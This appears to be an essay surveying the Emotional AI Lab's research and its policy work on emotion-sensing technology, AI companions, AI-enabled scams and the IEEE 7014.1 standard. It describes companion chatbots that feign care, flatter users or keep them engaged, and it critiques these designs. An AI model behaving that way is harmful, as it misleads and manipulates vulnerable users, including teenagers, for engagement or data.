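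In November 2020 McStay, Rosner, Urquhart and Miyashita wrote to the United Nations. The Emotional AI Lab's *UN Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2020) recommended that policymakers think about outlawing marketing that draws on data about a child's emotions, whether it is aimed at the child or at the parents. It also urged care with the article of the UN's children's convention about developing a child to their fullest potential, presumably because a company could cite this aim to justify measuring a child more and more.

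Members of the wider public raised similar worries in the Cities project. In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) defined manipulation as denying someone the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. In 2021 they held ten online focus groups with 46 people, of whom 13 were older adults, 12 were aged 18 to 34, 11 belonged to ethnic minorities and 10 identified as disabled. A moderator led each group through an interactive story about emotional AI in everyday life. At most stages, participants made a choice, discussed it, and then saw one fairly good and one less good outcome of the same technology.

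In one scene, a shopper considers buying a friend's child a toy dinosaur that responds to the child's voice with 99 roars, grunts, coos and head movements, and gives the parents advice. Some participants liked it. Ron, from one of the older groups, thought the advice was a way to sell things, because a toy that detects a child stuttering over words can direct the parents to a product for it. His point explains why the lab wanted a marketing ban to cover parents as well as children.

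In another scene, a dancing polar bear on Facebook tempts the viewer to click on a faked video of David Attenborough. The good outcome is a page correcting false claims about climate change, and the bad one is a stream of conspiracy theories. Participants talked about friends and relatives who had believed such things, and two people in the younger groups said convincing posts had fooled them for a while.

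People brought up manipulation although the moderators did not set out to ask about it, which supports the finding. But it's not surprising that false information worried them, because they had already seen a deepfake and a conspiracy theory about vaccines in the story, and in one group the moderator asked whether profiling emotions as well as likes would "make it worse".

The team next asked 2,068 UK adults about ten uses of emotional AI, in a survey that ICM Unlimited ran in summer 2022. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and toys.

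Surveys like this record how people react to a short description of something many of them have never knowingly used. A government that wants the public to trust AI needs to know this, and repeating the same question can show whether opinion is changing. But the answers can't show that a toy manipulates anyone, or whether a worried parent would still buy it.

Bakir, Laffer and colleagues acknowledged that the question of actual effects remains largely unresolved. They cited experiments, run in collaboration with Meta, that changed people's social media feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The changes had large effects on what people saw and did online, but no measurable effect on their political attitudes or belief in false claims. The experiments came late in the campaign and couldn't test how a whole society might respond. Still, the results pose a problem for *Optimising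 Emotions*, in which Bakir and McStay blamed the pursuit of emotion for false information online. Their account of how false stories spread survives, because the changes did affect what people saw, but the results count against the assumption that seeing such stories changes what people believe.

### *Automating Empathy* and driver monitoring

McStay published *Automating Empathy* with Oxford University Press in December 2023, in an open-access edition. He had introduced its central term, "automated empathy", in an essay on classroom technology (McStay, 2022). He used it for systems that identify, quantify, judge and respond to emotions, attention, intention and cognitive states. The term "emotional AI" does not quite suit a camera that checks whether pupils are concentrating, because concentration isn't an emotion.

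In the book, McStay argues that the methods for inferring what people feel are incomplete and problematic, and traces them to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. He still looks for principles under which systems that use these methods could do some good, in fields including education, policing and transport, rather than rejecting them outright.

Cars make a good test of this argument. Design Informatics' *Emotional AI in Cities* lists two publications by Urquhart and McStay on the subject. A camera facing the driver can measure how long their eyelids stay closed, and the car can sound an alarm. Other software can use the same pictures to guess the driver's mood. Mantello's report describes a Honda assistant that gauges moods in the car to personalise the journey and could also inform insurance rates.

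The broad term is useful here because both functions can run on the same equipment. A law that covered only emotion would miss the drowsiness alarm, and a driver who accepts a camera for safety may later get mood detection through a software update. But the term is less helpful for judging the two functions. Barrett's objection to reading emotion from faces is strong against mood detection, since a frowning driver may have the sun in their eyes. It is much weaker against drowsiness detection, because closed eyelids are part of falling asleep and engineers can check the inference against other signs.

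The two cases also differ under McStay's objection to appropriating human experience for gain. A drowsiness alarm protects the driver and everyone else on the road, while an insurer who charges drivers more for looking angry uses their feelings to make money. Similarly, EU rules already require drowsiness warnings in new cars but forbid manufacturers to give third parties the data from those systems. The purpose of the system and the later use of its data therefore seem to matter more than whether it counts as empathic.

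### What teenagers think of AI companions

People tell chatbots how they feel, so a chatbot can respond to feelings without a camera. *Do AI Companions Understand?* (McStay and Bakir, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,009 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 who used an AI companion, meaning a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The polling company Walnut Unlimited ran the survey in November 2025. Responsible AI UK funded it, as well as the lab's work on technical standards.

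Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) gave the main results. Of the teenage users, 56% believed AI companions can think or understand, but 77% said they cannot feel. Just over half (53%) had moderate to complete trust in the information and advice they received, and 13% distrusted it. About half (52%) had confided something important or serious to an AI at least once, while 44% would never choose an AI over a real person for a serious matter. Conversations with AI were less satisfying than those with friends for 44% of users and more satisfying for 32%. Two thirds thought AI had no effect on their friendships, 26% thought it was helping them make more friends, and 7% said it was replacing some of their friends.

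All of these are percentages of users. The university also reported that 96% of respondents had used at least one of 31 listed applications as a companion, and the student news site The Tab reported this as 96% of teenagers. A better estimate is about 79%, based on figures McStay (2026) gave in *Intimate Functionality*: the survey screened 1,279 teenagers and found 270 who were not users. This is close to the 72% of 1,060 teenagers that Michael Robb reported from an American survey in spring 2025.

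The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a companion. ChatGPT was by far the most common choice, at 78% of users. The most common reason for use was to get advice, and the least common was romance and sex, at about 5%. McStay used these results to criticise the British government's plan, announced in June 2026, to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, arguing that any policy aimed at a separate category of companion apps would miss most of the use. The figures support his argument, but they also make it less clear what he is counting, because someone who asks ChatGPT how to revise for an exam has asked for advice, and few people would call that companionship. The 52% who had confided something serious are better evidence of companionship.

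McStay sometimes claimed more than the results support. He wrote that nearly a quarter of users believe AI can feel, but this assumes that everyone who did not reject the idea accepted it, and some may have been unsure. He also described 7% as withdrawing into relationships with AI, when they had said only that AI was replacing some of their friendships. And he suggested that teenagers trust AI's advice partly because they see a mind in it. To test that, he would have to compare trust among those who think AI understands and those who don't, and even a difference would not show whether the trust or the belief came first.

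Bakir was more cautious. She warned against "moral panic", supported efforts to prevent the extreme cases reported in the United States, and called for research that follows teenagers over time. Such research would help establish whether lonely teenagers turn to chatbots or chatbots make some teenagers lonelier, which can't be determined from the poll. She and McStay are also writing a book, *A Bit Alive*, about AI systems that behave as if they have feelings or interests without being sentient in any meaningful sense.

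### AI scams in Nigeria and the UK

Criminals can exploit the same willingness to confide. In *Weaponised Empathy*, Bakir, McStay and Ugochukwu (2026) studied how scammers based in Nigeria use AI against victims in the UK and elsewhere. In a three-month project, the three researchers held a policy workshop in Abuja in February 2026 and interviewed a European technology investor, founders of Nigerian financial technology firms, and British regulators. Chiemezie Ugochukwu is writing a doctoral thesis on the subject under McStay's supervision.

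The Emotional AI Lab's *Resolving the Future of Empathic AI Scams* describes how AI helps scammers. A scammer can clone a relative's voice from a small sample of audio, or fake a celebrity's endorsement on video. Chatbots can keep up a convincing conversation with a victim without getting tired, which matters in romance scams, where winning trust takes time. AI coding tools also let people with little technical skill start scamming.

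Bakir and her co-authors argued that AI had amplified an old scam culture but had not created it. They said that people turn to scams under economic strain and find ways to justify them, while online platforms make scamming easier and the law has not kept up. They therefore thought technical and legal measures would fail without education and jobs. They recommended digital skills training with matching jobs, investment in detecting deepfakes, and a broader agreement between Britain and Nigeria that would also hold platforms accountable.

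The economic argument is plausible, but the listed participants were not the best placed to confirm it. They include no victims and no scammers, who could explain why they do it. Company founders and investors also stand to benefit from the report's first priority, building trust in Nigeria's technology sector. The recommendation on jobs is the most important, because if fraud pays better than the available work, training alone could produce more capable fraudsters.

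## Advice to regulators and the IEEE standard on emulated empathy

Since 2015, McStay has advised people who write rules, and his audiences have changed with his subject. According to Bangor University, he started with advertising bodies. He advised the Committee of Advertising Practice, which writes Britain's advertising codes, on the ethics of emotion-sensitive technology. He also advised the European arm of the Internet Advertising Bureau, a trade body. A year later he was encouraging trade bodies to consider meaningful consent even for posters like Bahio's.

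### Parliament, the UN and the regulators

In 2017 McStay sent a report on emotional AI to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence. He and Bakir also took their research on fake news to a House of Commons inquiry, then summarised and analysed every written submission on combating fake news that the inquiry had received by April 2017. McStay appeared before the Commons committee as an invited witness in 2018.

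In 2019 the two of them turned to political campaigning, urging a parliamentary group on electoral transparency to give campaigners incentives to run civil and informative campaigns. A submission to another Lords committee proposed an ethical code of conduct. These proposals addressed political falsehoods, which cutting off advertising income would do little to stop. But a code of conduct works only if all rival parties follow it, and a party that breaks it may gain an advantage.

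The UN human rights office received a report from McStay on privacy and emotional AI in 2018, and he took part in a UN expert workshop on privacy the same year. In June 2026 he gave evidence to two all-party parliamentary groups, one on AI and one on children's online safety. (These are informal groups of MPs and peers, with no power to make law.)

McStay first advised the Information Commissioner's Office in 2015, sat on its technology advisory panel in 2022 and 2023, and has served on it again since 2024. He also belongs to a group that advises Ofcom, the communications regulator, on research into media literacy.

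His advice to Canada shows most clearly what he wants from the law. In *The Machine-Readable Child*, Rosner and McStay (2025) examined whether PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, could govern emotional AI in children's education, toys, games and AI companions. They interviewed regulators, child advocates and privacy experts, and compared the law with EU rules and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They argued that children are still developing emotional skills, are easy to manipulate and often don't know that a device is collecting data. They judged PIPEDA ill-suited to deterring harm to children because it has no specific protections for children's data, biometric data or data about emotions.

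They recommended changes to the law and wrote a privacy impact assessment for makers and sellers of these products. A toy company can use the assessment now, without waiting for legislators to act. The privacy commissioner's office funded the project but said the opinions were the authors' own.

The Emotional AI Lab's *News* reported in October 2026 that Canada's new Children's Privacy Code addresses emotional analytics. In November it reported that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of British regulators, had covered AI companions in a report on consumers and AI. McStay had worked on the subject for the Canadian commissioner and had spoken to the British forum. But regulators can take up a widely discussed problem for many reasons, so the overlap isn't enough to credit him with either text.

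### Empathy without a sensor

Much of McStay's recent advice concerns machines that fit badly into rules about emotion recognition. A general-purpose chatbot can respond to someone's emotions without scanning their face or labelling them "sad". If someone types that their father has died, the chatbot can offer condolences because its model learned from human writing, in which people tend to answer such news kindly, even if its developers didn't set out to make it comforting. In a 2024 interview with IEEE, McStay said that a company may build empathy in, or the appearance of it may arise from how the model behaves, and he wanted guardrails for both.

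Accuracy therefore matters less than in the argument about reading emotions from faces. A chatbot's condolences can be apt and still mislead the reader about whether anyone is sorry. *Emotional AI* and much of the debate around it concentrated on measuring emotion. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, by scholars outside the lab, similarly argues that the debate has overemphasised emotion recognition and neglected chatbots that invite people to confide and then act as if they care.

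McStay explains what such a chatbot lacks by imagining someone lost in a building just before a meeting. A passer-by knows that mild panic from experience and may feel compelled to help. McStay calls this strong empathy. Weak empathy means watching, judging and responding appropriately without sharing the feeling, which he thinks is all machines are capable of. He doesn't think weak empathy is bad, and would be happy for an AI system to get him to the meeting. He objects when people are led to mistake weak empathy for strong, and when a company uses a show of care to get people to reveal personal data.

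Some products combine emulated empathy with the older practice of measuring emotion. In a guest post for Responsible AI UK, McStay and Bakir discussed a collaboration between Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Hume, whose software analyses emotional signals. They thought Hume was more precise and credible than older emotion recognition companies, but it still inferred inner states from outward signs. When combined with a language model, it could interpret someone's emotions and respond in conversation. They set aside the question of whether brains and computers might be functionally equivalent.

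The case for regulation doesn't depend on answering that question. People practise weak empathy too. A tired nurse may comfort a patient while feeling very little, and nobody calls it fraud. But the nurse, unlike a chatbot, is answerable for what happens next. McStay and Bakir mention accountability as well as care, and accountability is the firmer basis for rules because a regulator can establish who is responsible for a product without settling what the product feels.

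### The argument about Character.ai

In *Move fast and break people*, Bakir and McStay (2025) applied these ideas to Character.ai, a platform where people chat with AI-generated characters, some fictional and some representing real people. They assessed the platform's design and the first US civil lawsuit against it, which began in 2024 after a teenage user's suicide.

Bakir and McStay began with Character.ai's roleplay, which users can find hard to separate from real life. The models that play "edgy" characters have few constraints, so conversations can include material that a more restricted assistant would avoid. The characters also seem human and caring, which Bakir and McStay considered dishonest. They thought these features could confuse users and detach them from reality, and that the platform's safety measures had to allow for the most vulnerable. They accepted that AI companions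 have benefits, and recommended changes to their design and governance without calling for an end to them.

Anyone can check the premises about design by using the platform. The claim that the design causes harm depends much more on the lawsuit, and a legal complaint is one side's account. A single death also can't show how often these conversations do harm. A regulator may not need to know how often before requiring safeguards for children, but the frequency would matter a great deal in deciding whether to ban the product.

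Most of the teenage users in the lab's later poll said that AI companions cannot feel, which is a further difficulty for the charge of dishonesty. People can know that a character is artificial and still become attached to it, as readers of novels do, so correcting a false belief may not protect them. In the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public from negative relationships* (2026), Laffer said, "Just saying 'this is AI' is often not enough." He wanted AI companions to be designed with repeated reminders that they are synthetic and with features that limit overuse.

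### Why soft law

*Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025), which McStay wrote with Bakir, asks whether ethical standards should fill gaps in legislation. It begins with the EU's AI Act, which defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. McStay and Bakir argue that this definition reflects an older criticism of the technology, that it reduces feelings to labels and reads them from the body as physiognomists read character.

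McStay and Bakir then argued that empathy can be incidental to how a system works, and that some newer systems respond to feeling without labelling it. For example, a voice assistant might speak more slowly when a caller's voice shakes, without ever labelling the caller "upset". A law built around labelled emotions deals poorly with such a system. They concluded that soft law can help when a criticism is subtle but significant, guidance has to anticipate new technology, or developers need detailed recommendations. They thought soft law would be particularly useful to research ethics committees.

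The gap is clearest for chatbots that use only text, since they can respond to feelings without any biometric data. Other parts of the AI Act still apply to them. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and the Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But neither rule specifies how affectionate a chatbot should be with a lonely person, which guidance for developers can address.

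### AEGIS and the two standards

McStay was already leading a project to write such guidance, AEGIS ("Automated Empathy – Globalising International Standards"), which the Emotional AI Lab announced in *New project with Responsible AI UK* (2023). Bangor University's *Automated Empathy* dates the project from November 2023 to May 2025 and lists McStay as principal investigator. Responsible AI UK funded it with public research money. The Emotional AI Lab's *GPAI standards* lists the other leads as Bakir, Laffer, Phoebe Li of the University of Sussex and Ben Bland, who was already leading IEEE's work on empathic technology.

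The team ran workshops with collaborators in Japan, Indonesia and Tanzania. Laffer explained in *Automating Empathy, Globalising International Standards* that companies offer AI partners across borders, while supposedly global governance tends to follow Western liberal norms. Participants differed in how they understood ethical and technical terms, and in how willing they were to accept AI partners into their social relationships. Laffer held that no culture is innately right. That is a good rule for running a workshop, but the standard's drafters still have to choose when two views conflict.

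IEEE has two standards on emulated empathy. Bland chaired the working group for IEEE 7014-2024, which covers the ethics of empathic technology in general, including systems that measure or simulate emotions. IEEE authorised the work in June 2019 and published the standard five years later (IEEE, 2024). McStay chaired the group for IEEE 7014.1-2026, which extends the earlier standard to general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants, co-pilots and the like. According to IEEE (2026), the organisation authorised that project in March 2024, and its standards board approved the text on 12 February 2026. The 55-page standard came out that June.

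IEEE 7014 is a full standard, a type of document that can set requirements, worded with "shall", for anyone who claims to conform. IEEE 7014.1 is a "recommended practice", which mostly uses "should".

Anyone can join an IEEE working group. Members draft the text and try to reach consensus, a ballot follows, and then the board decides. IEEE scheduled the 7014.1 meetings for 90 minutes on the fourth Wednesday of each month at 14:00 UTC, which is mid-afternoon in Bangor and 11 p.m. in Tokyo. McStay called this a fairness problem and wanted IEEE to let people work and vote at different times. The group later added meetings for other time zones.

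McStay also tried to recruit people who thought they knew too little about AI. One member, a misinformation expert, worried about not understanding how language models work but turned out to be a world authority on deception. That knowledge was relevant to the group, for which Bakir and McStay (2024) wrote a white paper on whether deception in emulated empathy is innately bad.

About 70 people worked on the text over 18 months, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. Their 29 recommendations cover a product's life from concept to decommissioning. Developers should be open that the system is a machine and not overstate what it understands. They should avoid manipulation, flattery and tricks that keep people using the product, and design for users' wellbeing instead of time spent. They should protect intimate data and, where appropriate, keep "erotic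 role play, and other adult material" away from children.

The recommendations also cover "ghostbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. The dead person may not have consented to this, and a ghostbot may comfort a mourner but may also disrupt grieving. Laffer, echoing McStay, wants a reasonable period to pass after a death before anyone can create one.

Some of this is much easier to check than the rest. An auditor can test whether a chatbot offers sexual roleplay to an account registered to a 14-year-old. It's harder to tell whether a company has designed for wellbeing, because a chatbot that remembers a user's bad day may be both more helpful and harder to stop using.

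The timing of the standards weakens the argument that soft law can anticipate new technology, though the argument that it can be more detailed holds up better. OpenAI released ChatGPT while IEEE was still working on the first standard. By the time IEEE published the second, California's law on companion chatbots was already in force, and legislators in other American states had introduced dozens of bills.

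The IEEE Standards Association gave McStay its Standards Medallion in October 2026, according to the lab. The association awards several each year, and IEEE SA's *Awards Ceremony 2025* (2025) lists at least six recipients. The medal recognises work on standards and does not show that companies have adopted the standard on emulated empathy.

### Who could enforce it

IEEE can't fine a company for ignoring 7014.1, and Laffer described its recommendations as non-binding while the group was drafting them. They gain force only if someone else adopts them. The lab suggests that regulators and courts cite the document as evidence of reasonable design. For instance, a lawyer suing a chatbot company could ask why it had ignored published good practice. A school or hospital could also write the recommendations into a contract. In the EU, though, following an IEEE standard does not give a company the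 legal presumption of compliance that comes with following the official European standards for the AI Act.

Companies that profit from long conversations arguably have the least reason to follow voluntary advice to discourage them. In *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) responded to this objection by arguing for soft law combined with regulatory safeguards. He gave part of his reasoning in a 2024 interview, saying that standards matter more in countries that don't intend to write detailed AI laws, and that even countries with advanced laws are interested in focused standards to support them.

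This largely concedes the objection, since it relies on the law to compel companies. Laffer's commercial argument also depends on the law. He thinks guardrails are in companies' long-term interest because the companies are getting bad publicity, but that publicity comes from lawsuits. Combining standards with law is still sensible.

In February 2026, the British government announced that it would make all AI chatbot providers meet the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, which Ofcom can enforce with large fines (University of Technology Sydney, UTS, 2026). But the law may still leave a lot out, since a chatbot that flatters someone into talking all night isn't necessarily producing anything illegal. The 7014.1 recommendations deal with flattery, but companies are free to ignore them unless a regulator, court or customer takes them up.

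### Consultancy and independence

McStay also works as a private consultant. On his personal website, he offers ethics assessments, research into evidence and public opinion, and workshops to organisations whose technology affects behaviour, emotion or wellbeing, including platforms, health providers, financial services and public bodies. He is also a qualified assessor for IEEE CertifAIEd, a scheme that evaluates AI systems against ethical criteria. From 2016 to 2018 he sat on the advisory board of Sensing Feeling, a retail consortium's project on emotional AI.

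The Emotional AI Lab's statement of independence applies to its research, so it doesn't conflict with private consultancy by the lab's director. Many academics combine research with consultancy. The lab says it works with industry, and McStay publicly lists the consultancy and the board seat.

The Sensing Feeling role overlapped with his interviews for *Emotional AI*. Such a role can teach a researcher more about an industry than an hour's interview, but it can also make the industry's problems more familiar to him than those of its critics. A regulator taking his advice on a product would want to know whether its maker was a client, as with any adviser.
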